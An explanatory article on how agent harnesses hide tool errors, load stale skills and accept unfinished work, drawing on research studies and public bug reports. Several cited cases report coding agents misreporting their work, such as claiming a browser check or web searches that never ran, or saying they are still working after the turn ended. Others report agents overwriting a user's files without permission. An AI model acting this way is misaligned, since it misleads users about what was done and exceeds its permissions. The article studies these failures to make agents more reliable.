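# Failure modes of agent scaffolding: error concealment, stale skills and premature completion

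## What is an agent harness, and when is a failure its fault?

A language-model agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by using a language model to operate other software. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are the best-known kind, and companies also build agents that search the web, fill in forms or deal with customers. The language model, or base model, only turns text into more text. Other code turns that text into actions, supplies the tools, selects the model's input, stores procedures for later use and determines when a task is over. Engineers call this code the harness, or scaffolding.

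"An agent is a model plus a harness", write Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues in *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding harnesses. They date the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026, and people still use "harness" in different ways. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), some mean the whole product and others only the part that coordinates the work. An "evaluation harness" is different software, which runs a finished agent against a set of test tasks. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* separates the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts. This distinction matters for blame because a database can change without any fault in the harness, though the harness may still be at fault for how it handles the change.

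A harness can hide an error from the model, supply a stored procedure that no longer works, or accept unfinished work as finished. Harnesses fail in other ways too, but these three are particularly harmful together because a run that contains all of them can look exactly like a success.

### The agent loop

Every harness is built around a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and their arguments, a note on the working directory and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. If the reply is a tool call, the harness parses and executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop can run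 for hundreds of calls, and it stops when the model replies with a message and no further tool call.

The model doesn't interact directly with the shell or the server. It receives a text account of what happened there, and the harness determines what that account contains.

Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, but the turn ends when the agent sends a message. A harness with no further check therefore stops based on what the agent says about its work, whatever state the files are in. This is reasonable when a person is there to reply, but much less so when the agent runs unattended.

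The prompt keeps growing during a long run, but every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process in one call. When the conversation in Codex passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. The model can no longer use anything the shorter version leaves out.

A harness doesn't require much code. Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, implements the loop and everything around it in about 100 lines and has one tool. Claude Code, at the other end of the range, has 43.

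### Seven layers

In *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues map more than 170 open-source projects onto seven layers. Execution, tools, context and lifecycle form the working core, which the observability, verification and governance layers monitor and constrain.

| Layer | What it covers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Execution environment | Where actions run, and within what limits | A container that keeps the agent's commands away from the rest of the machine |
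| Tool interface | How the model finds and calls tools, and what comes back | The description of a refund tool, plus the code that sends the request |
| Context and memory | What the model sees at each step | A summary that replaces the first hour of a long session |
| Lifecycle | The order of steps, retries and stopping | A rule that retries a timed-out call twice and then gives up |
| Observability | The record of the run | A log of every request with the server's original reply |
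| Verification | Checks on the work | A test suite that must pass before the harness accepts a code change |
| Governance | What the agent may do, and who approves it | A rule that a manager must approve large refunds |

Other authors divide the harness differently. Barbaste and colleagues also use seven parts, but they include one for plug-ins and other extensions and none for verification. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses six and combines verification with governance. Li and colleagues' scheme suits the study of hidden failures because it separates the code that runs a tool, the code that records what the tool returned and the code that checks the result. One of these can work while another is broken. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found flaws in all seven layers across 30 open-source agents,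 then used this scheme to diagnose failed runs.

### Three failures and where they sit

Error concealment means that the harness removes, alters or fails to pass on evidence that something went wrong. It can happen in the tool interface, where code called a wrapper translates an outside service's replies for the model. It can also happen in the context layer, when compaction drops an error message from the summary. If the log also lacks the original error, the fault extends to observability, and a person who investigates later has no more evidence than the model had.

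A skill is a stored procedure, written as text or code, that an agent can load and follow in later tasks. Nine of the eleven harnesses in the study by Barbaste and colleagues support skills in a common file format. A skill is stale when its instructions no longer match the software they describe, which can happen without anyone editing the file. United Nations University warns of a different problem, "procedural drift", in which changes to a persistent skill file alter the agent's later behaviour. Staleness is mainly a defect of context and memory, because the skill reaches the model as part of the prompt. Verification is also partly at fault when a readiness check before the run could have exposed the mismatch.

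Premature completion happens when a run ends with the task treated as finished before the work meets its requirements. The completion signal is the agent's declaration that it has finished, and the completion check is the rule the harness uses to accept or reject it. The fault lies in lifecycle, which ends the run, and in verification, which should provide the evidence for ending it.

### Three refunds that never happened

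Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and an employee asks it to refund orders 101, 102 and 103. Months earlier, a colleague saved a skill with instructions to send a request with the order number to /v1/refunds. The payments team has since retired that address in favour of /v2/refunds. A programmer also made the tool wrapper catch any error and return an empty result marked "success", so that one failed request would not crash a whole session. The harness ends the run as soon as the model sends "done".

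| Step | What the model saw | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | "Refund orders 101, 102 and 103" | The shop owes three customers money |
| The harness loads the skill | Instructions to use /v1/refunds | That address no longer works |
| The model requests a refund for order 101 | "Success", with an empty result | The server replied with error 410, "Gone"; no money moved |
| The model requests refunds for orders 102 and 103 | "Success" twice more, both empty | Two more errors; no money moved |
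| The model sends "done: three refunds issued" | Nothing; the run is over | No customer has a refund, and the harness records a finished task |

The last message is a false success, a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. The model had some basis for the claim, because its context contained three results marked "success".

Fixing each defect alone leads to a different result. With a current skill, the refunds go through, but the faulty wrapper goes unnoticed until some other call fails. With a wrapper that passes errors on, the model receives the error saying that the address is gone, and it can look for the new one or tell the employee that no refund went out. A completion check that looked for three refund records in the payments system would reject the "done". This would show the model that the refunds were missing, but the wrapper would still hide the reason.

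Chen and colleagues describe a similar real run from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated versions of everyday apps. The agent had to create a payment request in the payment app Venmo, but it left out the recipient's email address, which the documentation it had just looked up listed as a required field. The harness hid the resulting error and treated the step as successful, although nothing had changed in the app. Its completion guard then counted that status as progress and let the agent declare the task complete. Chen and colleagues specify a repair that shows the error and requires evidence of an actual payment request before the run may end.

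There is no stale skill in the AppWorld run. The original mistake was the model's own.

### A test for blame

The refund case suggests assigning fault by asking whether the same model, given the same task and a sound harness, would have succeeded or at least reported failure. If so, the harness is at least partly to blame. If the model would still have failed in the same way and claimed success, the model is at fault.

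The words "or reported failure" cover tasks that the agent could not have completed. Suppose the new refund address required a permission that the agent did not have. No wrapper or skill could have produced the refunds, but a sound harness would have let the model detect the problem and report it to the employee, who could have issued the refunds by hand.

Language models do not give the same output every time, so the answer to the test is properly a difference between two probabilities. Call it a good ending when the agent either completes the task or correctly reports that it has not. For a given task and a given model *M*, the share of failure that the harness accounts for is

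P(good ending | *M*, sound harness) − P(good ending | *M*, actual harness).

In the refund example the second term is close to zero. If the same model would reach a good ending nine times in ten with a sound harness, the difference is about 0.9 and nearly all of the trouble comes from the harness. If it would do so only one time in ten, repairing the harness would be worthwhile and would still leave a bad agent. (These figures are illustrations. Measuring the real ones takes repeated runs of the same case.)

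There is good reason to think the harness often makes a large difference. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Trivedy at LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. He kept the model fixed, changed only the prompts and other parts of the harness, and raised the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 52.8% to 66.5%. From this and two similar results, they argue that the harness, and not the model alone, limits reliability in practice. This claim is somewhat stronger than the results support. A third of the tasks still failed with the better harness, and the gain does not measure the repair of defects alone, because the changes included new support, such as prompts for the agent to check its own work. There is also evidence that the harness matters less. The 100-line mini-SWE-agent has reported scores on a standard coding benchmark in the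 same range as harnesses about a thousand times its size, though Barbaste and colleagues caution that these figures are self-reported and come from different models at different dates.

Defining a "sound" harness is harder. *Harness Engineering for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the harness as support that makes up for what the model cannot yet do reliably. Without a limit, that view would make every failure a harness failure, because someone could always have added more support, up to replacing the model with a script that issues the refunds. The test needs a more modest standard. A sound harness gives the model true tool results and current instructions, and checks the outcome against the stated task before accepting a completion signal, but it does not do the model's reasoning. Even this standard depends on how the agent is used, because a harness with no completion check is defective if the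 agent works unattended but arguably fine if a person reviews every result.

Many failures have causes in both the model and the harness. In the refund case, a more careful model might have noticed that a successful refund should return a reference number, and looked up the orders before declaring them done. Changing either the model or the harness would then have prevented the failure, which is why shares of blame need not add up to one hundred percent. In the AppWorld run, the model omitted a field it could have included, and the harness kept it from noticing the omission. Li and colleagues therefore recommend treating a benchmark score as a property of the model and harness together, and United Nations University recommends the same for deployed agents.

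Developers still usually have a practical reason to look at the harness first. Retraining a base model is expensive, as Chen and colleagues note, and most teams that build agents cannot do it, while a wrapper is a few lines of code. But the part that is easiest to fix is not always the part that caused the failure. If the wrapper in the refund case had passed on all three errors and the model had written "done" anyway, the false report would have been the model's fault, and the shop would still have needed a completion check to catch it.

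## How do harness defects arise?

Agent developers spend much of their effort on the harness. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected about 57,780 development records from 30 popular open-source agents, including issues, pull requests, commits and release notes. They classified the records with their own agent. They labelled a small set by hand as examples, inspected the agent's classifications, revised its strategy and audited a sample by hand. Of all the records, 26,174 (45.3%) concerned the harness, and all 30 projects had some.

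That percentage reflects how much work a harness takes, but it is weak evidence of how often a harness makes a run fail. A record can describe an ordinary improvement, and a single repair can leave several records, such as an issue, the change that fixes it and a line in the release notes.

Flaws were most common in the lifecycle, tool interface and observability layers, and 29 of the 30 agents had flaws related to these layers. Typical lifecycle flaws are retry loops, lost task state and runs that finish too early. Tool interfaces have ambiguous descriptions, weak checks on arguments and error messages that the model can't act on. Logs lack the details needed to connect an outcome to a particular request or error. In the context layer, important evidence is missing or stale, and in the verification layer, checks accept work that had no effect. Sandboxes leak state or stall on interactive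 prompts, and governance rules are too weak for high-impact actions. Lifecycle flaws are more common in long-running agents, and verification flaws are more common in software built around benchmarks. Chen, Wang and colleagues used the repairs they found to design HarnessFix, which repairs harnesses automatically.

Some of these flaws are ordinary programming mistakes that would break any software, while others appear only when the model produces a particular kind of output.

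### Bugs that need a particular model output

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) defines a bug as "agent-reactive" if it appears only when the model behaves in a particular way and the harness code mishandles that behaviour. Codex issue 13491 is an example. When one agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the harness copies the first agent's conversation into the second agent's prompt, then adds a note that the next message is the second agent's own task. In the reported case, the second agent's model ignored the note, followed the copied conversation and began launching agents itself. An engineer who looked only at the harness code, or only at the model, would have had trouble finding the cause.

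To find such bugs, the researchers started with 32,373 issues from the public trackers of Codex, Google's coding agent Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Keyword filters left 11,288 bug reports whose steps included a call to a model, and 3,037 of these had enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers read those 3,037 reports and classified 255 (8.4%) as agent-reactive.

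The other 2,782 did not depend on what the model had written. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) also found many ordinary engineering faults. It examined 3,864 closed bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and traced 37.3% to errors in programming interfaces, integration or configuration.

Chen, Chen and colleagues classified each agent-reactive bug by its symptom and by the model behaviour that triggered it. In a silent error, the run looks normal but the result is wrong. A crash ends the session or leaves it unusable, whereas an error in the output replaces the normal reply with a raw error message and the session continues. In a retry loop, the agent repeats an action without progress, and in a hang it stops responding. Added up over the four projects, the counts are:

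| What the model did | Silent error | Crash | Error in output | Retry loop | Hang | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored a task instruction | 54 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 67 |
| Gave a tool an unexpected argument | 9 | 19 | 14 | 19 | 1 | 62 |
| Replied in the wrong format | 19 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 49 |
| Took a valid action that the harness could not handle | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 23 |
| Made a claim that contradicted the facts | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
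| Returned an empty response | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Overfilled the context window | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Used a tool or argument name that does not exist | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 108 | 71 | 34 | 33 | 9 | 255 |

Ignored instructions and false claims account for two thirds of the silent errors. Both usually appear as fluent, well-formed text that passes format checks. Software can more easily catch a malformed tool call or reply, and the symptom then depends largely on how the harness handles it.

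### Parsers written for one format

LangChain issue 1358 drew the most engagement in the sample, with 124 thumbs-up reactions and 81 comments. One of the framework's chat agents relies on the model to label its output with markers such as "Thought:" and "Action:", which a parser uses to find the next tool call. A user connected flan-t5-xl, an early open model from Google, which replied "Assistant, how can I help you today?" The reply was reasonable for a conversation but contained no markers, so the parser raised an error and the session crashed.

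The programmers wrote the parser for one reply format, but the framework let users plug in models that reply in other formats. LangChain and CrewAI account for 39 of the 49 format conflicts, and Codex and Gemini-CLI for the other ten. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that the two coding agents have fewer because their makers design the default models and the harness around similar formats. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes an OpenAI employee who confirms that the company trains its Codex models with the harness, so they learn its tools, loop and compaction together. This helps only if the user keeps the matching model.

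Developers often repair these conflicts by making the parser more tolerant or the prompt more explicit. One LangChain fix removes a stray "SQLQuery:" that the model had put before a database query, and another reminds the model to put its output in a JSON block. However, a parser that is too tolerant can accept replies it should reject. In CrewAI, half of the 16 format conflicts caused silent errors.

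*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examines 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, CrewAI and three similar frameworks. A quarter of the bugs were in the layer that connects the framework to the model, which includes the output parsers. Only 47% of the fixes in that layer came with tests. Without a test, a later change to the parser can bring the same bug back unnoticed.

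### Keeping the session alive

Harnesses differ most visibly in how they handle a bad tool argument. LangChain often passes the underlying programming error upwards, and 11 of its 12 cases were crashes. Gemini-CLI usually returns the error to the model so it can retry, and 13 of its 29 cases were retry loops. CrewAI tends to show the raw error as the tool's output, as it did in five of its seven cases.

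In CrewAI issue 668, the model called a tool for asking a coworker a question but left out the coworker's name. The harness set the missing name to `None`, Python's empty value, and ran the tool anyway. The tool then tried to read that value as text, and the user saw only "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'". The session kept running, but the error message didn't mention the missing name.

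In Gemini-CLI issue 5629, the model repeatedly failed to replace a passage in a file because its copy of the old passage did not match the file exactly. Each time, the harness reported that it had found no match, and the model reread the file and made the same kind of mistake, until the run reached its limit or the user closed the session. The harness was right to report the error, since the model needed that information to correct its mistake, but it should also have stopped once the retries were clearly making no progress. Developers added protection against infinite loops to Gemini-CLI in response to a different issue, but Chen, Chen and colleagues point out that a loop is harder to detect when the model varies its actions slightly.

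Other recovery code loses information. In Gemini-CLI issue 7223, when a model returned an empty response, the harness silently dropped the user's latest request and continued. A later workaround retries the call and shows an error if every attempt fails.

A harness can mishandle a timeout even when the model has made no mistake. In Codex issue 4337, the model ran an ordinary shell command that started a second process and then timed out. The harness killed the main process, but the second one kept the output channel open, so the harness waited indefinitely for the output to end.

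### Two silent errors, step by step

In Codex issue 5957, an agent was editing a Java project and was supposed to continue until the task was complete. It had already changed several files when the conversation grew long enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaced the conversation with a short summary. The summary left out those edits, so the model wrote a new plan as if it had just started. It then waited for the user, because the plan was a message to the user and, as OpenAI notes, any such message ends the turn in Codex. The user saw no crash or warning, and had to compare the chat history with the state of the files to discover that the agent had lost track of its work.

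*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), from OpenAI's Codex team, explains that Codex prompts the model to write this summary, so a poor summary is partly due to the model. But the harness carries out the file edits, so it could keep its own list of changed files and add that list to every summary.

Tibo's report followed complaints that Codex was getting worse. The team confirmed through evaluations that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. The team then changed the software to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

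Most coding sessions never reach compaction. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, found at least one compaction in 17.4% of 2,739 Codex sessions and 4.4% of 5,319 Claude sessions. But the affected Codex sessions averaged more than four compactions each, so the risk falls mostly on long tasks, where there is also more progress to lose.

The lost information often still exists outside the prompt. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery*, describes a Codex agent that loses track of its work after compaction but can reconstruct it from files and history when the user tells it to look. This is one person's experience, but it suggests a simple fix, which is to have the harness tell the agent to check those sources after every compaction.

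Leaving the history uncompressed can also cause failures. In CrewAI issue 3843, a user asked for one database record and the agent retrieved ten thousand. The harness added them all to the context, and the next request exceeded the model's limit. The agent crashed, so the user could see that something had gone wrong.

In Codex issue 6562, the model invented an entire check of a web application, and no information had been lost. The agent reported that it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and observed the data in a request. These steps would have been a sensible check, but the user had never given the agent access to the tools it would have needed, and the harness had no record of any such calls.

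A user could discover this only by comparing the agent's account with its permissions and the log of tool calls. The harness had the same log but passed the account on without comparing the two. This is harder to automate than checking a tool argument, because software must first work out from ordinary prose which actions the agent claims to have taken. Some cases would still be simple. In CrewAI issue 3154, an agent returned what looked like web search results although its search tool had never run. A rule that search results must come from a search call would have caught this.

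### The dispute over who should fix them

Users mostly want changes to the harness. Among the 255 agent-reactive bugs, users submitted their own harness code for 114, complained about the harness in another 49, and blamed both the harness and the model in five. Only seven reports blamed the model alone. Developers merged a harness change for 62 of the bugs and explicitly attributed 39 to the model. They responded to another 116 without settling where the fix belonged, and did not respond to the remaining 38.

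Open disagreement is less common than no decision at all. Chen, Chen and colleagues count 19 bugs, or 7%, where users wanted a harness repair and developers blamed the model. Of the 114 bugs for which users had written code, 43 ended with a merged change. Some of the delay is probably because a bug is hard to reproduce when it depends on a long conversation, the state of the files and one unlucky model output. Tools such as *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) help by automatically reproducing harness bugs from user reports.

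The disagreement is sharpest over ignored instructions and false claims. In Codex issue 5807, a user reported that the agent had overwritten their changes to a file without permission, and suggested that the harness record the file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and said, "This needs to be addressed at the model level." In issue 10828, the agent wrote that it was continuing to work and would return when it had results, but its turn had already ended and it did no more work. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly. The developer answered that little besides further model training would help.

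The developers have a point about the limits of guardrails. A harness can reject a missing argument with a simple rule, but it cannot easily check whether a fluent answer followed every instruction. The reply to issue 5807 suggests that at least one obvious guardrail had already worked less well than hoped. The user's case is stronger in issue 10828. The harness can detect that a turn has ended, and it could display a notice regardless of how the model phrased its last message. The work would still be unfinished, but the user would know to stop waiting for it.

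A developer's choice also depends on what they can change. OpenAI and Google train the models behind their coding agents, while LangChain and CrewAI have to work with models from many suppliers, so a promise to improve the model is of little use to them.

OpenAI chose to address at least one such problem in both the model and the harness. Tibo describes cases in which Codex failed to apply an edit, and the model responded by deleting and recreating the file. If something interrupted the agent between those steps, the file was lost. The team planned to train future models not to do this and, in the meantime, to use the harness to restrict risky sequences of edits.

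Behaviour that looks like a model fault can also come from other software. During the same investigation, the team traced answers that switched language mid-sentence to a bug in the code that constrains the model's output. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

### What issue trackers leave out

Issue trackers contain only failures that someone noticed and reported. Silent errors (108) are probably undercounted relative to crashes (71), because a user who believes a false report that a check was finished has no reason to complain. Trackers also don't record how many runs went well, so none of these figures is a failure rate.

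The selection rules may also distort comparisons between projects. Chen, Chen and colleagues included a Codex or Gemini-CLI issue if it had either a linked code change or at least three commenters besides its author, but a LangChain issue needed both. Crashes made up 37 of LangChain's 47 bugs but only two of Codex's 82. Much of this gap is consistent with how LangChain handles errors, but some of it may come from the stricter rule, since a crash is easier to reproduce and so more likely to lead to a code change. The researchers also divided most of the reading and discussed only the uncertain cases, so many of the labels reflect one person's first judgement.

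Other studies exclude the contested bugs by design. Zhang, Zhang and Tan kept only bugs with confirmed fixes and left out failures in which the code worked as intended but the model did not. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues used only closed reports and generally did not count a model's inaccuracy as a bug unless it was consistent. These rules are sensible for a study of software defects, but the resulting samples can't be used to estimate what share of failures the model causes.

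The choice of projects also affects the findings. Chen, Chen and colleagues left out Claude Code, which they list among agents that are closed-source or lack public trackers. Claude Code does have a public issue tracker, and Zhang, Uddin and colleagues took 2,343 of their bugs from it. The agent-reactive sample also covers each project from its first issue to April 2026, so it mixes reports about models as old as flan-t5-xl with reports about much more capable ones.

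## How does a harness hide errors from the model?

A harness can lose evidence of a failure at several points between the tool and the model, usually because of code written for a good reason. It can also lose that evidence later, through compaction, as in Codex issue 5957.

### Caught exceptions

A failed tool call usually raises an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it. The wrapper in the refund example caught every exception to keep the session running, but then returned what looked like an ordinary result.

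*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage agents cause, describes a bug in the software that ran its agents. A failed call produced a record with an error and no result. The software looked for the result, found none, and gave the model an empty object. An engineer could have found the full error in the log, where it appeared twice, but the model could not see it. The bug affected how people could interpret the runs, because the agent had been acting on empty results. The study's damage figures were unaffected because they came from comparing the state of the system before and after each run.

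A harness can avoid the crash without hiding the problem by returning the error to the model, as Gemini-CLI usually does with bad arguments. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that does this for tool errors in general.

An error can also lose information as it passes through the layers of a harness. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examines 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent that automated checks missed for some time. Five involved "error swallowing and dilution", in which one layer discards the error, or several layers strip out its cause until the alert is useless. The incidents come from a single system, and its two operators, Wu and an AI assistant, classified them without an independent check.

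### Automatic retries

Network requests often fail once and succeed a moment later, so many harnesses retry them automatically. This saves a model call and spares the user an error message. But if the harness passes on only the final result, the model receives no record of the failure or its cause.

Hiding a retry from the model matters most when the first attempt had an effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes timeouts that occur after a server has started or completed an action but before its reply reaches the agent. If the action was a refund, a retry could pay the customer twice while the harness reports only one success to the model.

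*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a related bug in Crewroom, a harness that Joshi built. Crewroom reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command kept running and finished its work, so any retry would have run it a second time. Retries in different layers of Crewroom also multiply. When a request to the model provider fails, one layer tries three times within each of six rounds started by another layer, for up to 18 attempts.

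*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests a harness that shows the model every automatic retry and its result. The harness retries at most twice after certain connection and Git errors, and each retry counts towards the agent's step limit. Every run that triggered retries recovered when the fault was temporary. When the fault was permanent, both retries failed in all 101 runs that triggered them, and the model could see those failures when it decided what to do next.

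Retries can also mislead the people who evaluate an agent. *No Task Fails Every Time* describes an evaluation harness that reran a whole task up to five times after any error and kept only the last attempt. If each attempt had a 30% chance of an error, five independent attempts would all fail only about 0.2% of the time, and the reported results would make the agent look almost free of errors. (The 30% is an illustration.)

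### Empty and partial results

An API lets one program send requests to another. Each reply carries a status code. Code 200 means the server handled the request successfully, but the server may not have understood every part of it.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) shows this with four requests to a commercial people-search service. A search for "vp" at companies in a certain size range found 28,417 people. Changing "vp" to "vice_president" gave zero results, because the service didn't recognise the term. Writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma gave 160,884, the same number as leaving the range out. All four replies had status 200.

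Engineers call this lenient handling. It keeps customers' programs working because a slightly wrong or outdated request still gets a reply. A programmer can check a few replies while writing a program, but an agent writes new requests as it goes, and often nobody checks them.

To find out when APIs fail silently, Li, Guo and colleagues sent altered requests to services from 27 vendors. They compared each reply with the replies to a valid request and to a request without the filter. All 111 bad requests produced an error when a machine-readable description listed the rules for a value, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only the written documentation listed them. A single validator between the researchers and the vendors produced 110 of the 111 errors, which makes the contrast less surprising, because a validator can enforce only the rules it has. The researchers disclose an affiliation with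 the company behind that validator. Still, the result supports the simple fix of putting the permitted values in the machine-readable description, so that a harness can reject a bad request before sending it.

Public research databases can also fail silently. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 and found at least one silent fault in 11. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. In another test, which 14 of the databases allowed, six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. The researchers chose plausible mistakes to look for silent failures, so these figures show how many of the databases have the weakness, not how often agents run into it.

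Nothing in such a reply looks wrong, so the harness has to send further queries to detect the fault. For a count of records that meet conditions *A* and *B*, Dip and colleagues use the rule

N(*A* and *B*) + N(*A* and not *B*) = N(*A*).

Suppose a catalogue has 400 human tissue samples, of which 30 come from the liver. A working API returns 30 for liver samples and 370 for the rest, which add up to 400. An API that ignores the liver filter returns 400 for both queries, and their sum of 800 doesn't match the catalogue's total. The check requires two extra queries for each condition.

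In these cases the service loses the evidence before the harness receives it. The harness is at fault only if it could reasonably have run such a check. A harness can also make an empty result more misleading. Joshi describes replacing empty output with a message such as "(completed with no output)", so that the model doesn't mistake it for a failure. This works if the harness has confirmed that the command succeeded. If the output is empty because other code swallowed an exception, the message is false.

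### Wrappers that drop information

An API reply can contain dozens of fields that the agent doesn't need. A wrapper that passes on only selected fields gives the model shorter, more uniform results, but whoever writes the wrapper has to guess in advance which fields will matter.

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited this kind of loss in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software. They count an interaction as a silent failure if it meets three conditions:

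1. The tool call appears to succeed.
2. The returned information is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task.
3. Nothing adequately discloses this limitation to the agent or user.

The audit treats each interaction as a chain from the agent through a wrapper and an API to the underlying tool, with seven possible locations for a failure. The tool itself may be limited. The API and the wrapper may each lack a function or offer only part of it. The agent may be unable to use a sound result, or may misinterpret it.

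The researchers randomly sampled 63 databases and other resources with more than 285 wrappers. An AI agent compared their documentation, websites, APIs and wrappers to find likely failures, and a second agent ran queries designed to trigger them. The published results cover 15 of the resources, with 104 wrappers and 198 test cases that two of the researchers checked by hand. One passage in the paper describes the choice of these 15 as random, but another says the researchers selected resources with documented candidate failures that could be investigated, which would tend to produce more failures than a random choice.

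Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures, or 46% of the test cases. They placed 52 in the API layer and 25 in the wrapper layer, and the most common problem was missing data or fields. Seven of the 15 resources failed in more than half of their test cases. Every test targeted a suspected defect, so these percentages aren't failure rates for ordinary use, and Singh and colleagues warn that the proportions aren't representative.

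The definition also covers more than error concealment. For example, the audit counts the lack of an API for KEGG Mapper, a set of tools on a biology website. This missing feature hides an error only if the agent answers as though it had used the tool. The audit's division between APIs and wrappers is also not always consistent. EMDB, a database of molecular structures, has a limit on search results that the audit attributes to the wrapper but in one place describes as a limit in the API.

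Some cases are clear wrapper defects. BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, returns measures of how complete and how contaminated each genome is. Its ToolUniverse wrapper leaves them out, so the agent can't tell a good genome from a poor one. For a clinical trial without posted results, another wrapper returns "success" with an empty list, although the trial registry's website displays "No Results Posted".

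Singh and colleagues use the term "silent amplification" for when an agent turns a small upstream limitation into a larger error by treating partial evidence as complete. For example, EMDB has over 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000. This limit does little harm to someone who knows about it, but an agent that treats the capped results as complete could falsely report that exactly 1,000 structures match.

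### Truncation in the context pipeline

Long output takes up space in the context window, and the harness usually sends it again with every later request. Cutting it can save a lot of money. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses. For one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, and one of the three causes was what the harness kept in the conversation history.

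Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured what such cuts remove. Their agent looks for the causes of deliberately introduced faults by reading Linux kernel traces, which are detailed records of a computer's activity. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, or 34%, before the model saw them. The context window had plenty of room for the missing text, since the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of it.

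The harness kept the first 6,000 characters of each result and dropped the rest. The results were in JSON, a text format with named fields, and every cut left invalid JSON. The fields always came in the same order, so the cuts kept removing the same information. In calls whose results were cut, a list near the start reached the model 99.3% of the time, while a later list reached it only 4.7% of the time.

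Processes that started during the recording appeared in the early list, while those already running appeared only in the later one. The agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults involving the first group, but only 0 to 24 of 60 involving the second.

The cuts did not reduce accuracy in a controlled test on faults in newly started processes, although this pattern suggests that they caused wrong diagnoses. Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness, then put the cut back without changing anything else. The agent was right in 14 of 15 runs with the repaired harness and 15 of 15 with the cut, but its median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68. They then reversed the order of the fields so that the cut removed the list containing the culprit. The agent again got 15 of 15, with a median of 76 calls, although they had expected accuracy to fall. The culprit was the busiest process in the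 trace, so it still appeared at the top of other tables.

If the service at fault is less active, it might not appear anywhere else. In a large recording from a real deployment, truncation removed all 128 records from the list that held the relevant evidence. The agent identified the right service in none of five runs with truncation and three of six without it. If truncation made no difference, all three successes would fall in the runs without truncation about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that truncation lowers accuracy. The evidence that it removes information and creates extra work is much stronger.

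Other stages of the pipeline lose information too. In an earlier set of runs, the harness divided each investigation among several workers, and 98 of the 554 workers passed no findings along. The stage that wrote the final diagnosis couldn't distinguish them from workers that had looked and found nothing.

Sehgal and colleagues give three reasons why teams don't notice truncation:

- It has little effect on speed. In recordings of two coding agents, waiting for the model took a median of 84% of the total time, so some extra tool calls barely show.
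- The context window looks almost empty, which gives no hint that the harness is discarding data.
- A common remedy covers up the symptom. Giving their agent a written procedure led to the same diagnosis with 35% of the tokens, so a team might see the improvement and stop looking.

Logs can make truncated tool output even harder to detect. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tested whether lowering a limit on tool output from 100,000 to 30,000 bytes affected an agent, but the logs had kept only 2,000-character previews, so nobody could tell whether either limit had ever cut anything. A few trial runs may also miss the problem. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark built around a chemistry simulator, the median output was about 1,500 characters, but 18.5% of outputs were at least 369,000 characters. A limit of 100,000 characters would leave most outputs intact but remove more than 70% of each of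 these long ones.

The study by Sehgal and colleagues covers one harness, one domain and one model, and the researchers wrote the faulty harness themselves. The controlled experiment used only five recordings of each type of fault. However, their survey of seven agent frameworks shows that existing frameworks also cut output this way. In some cases, langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and smolagents removes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. The survey didn't measure how much those cuts harmed the agents' performance.

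### One error in a 60,000-character log

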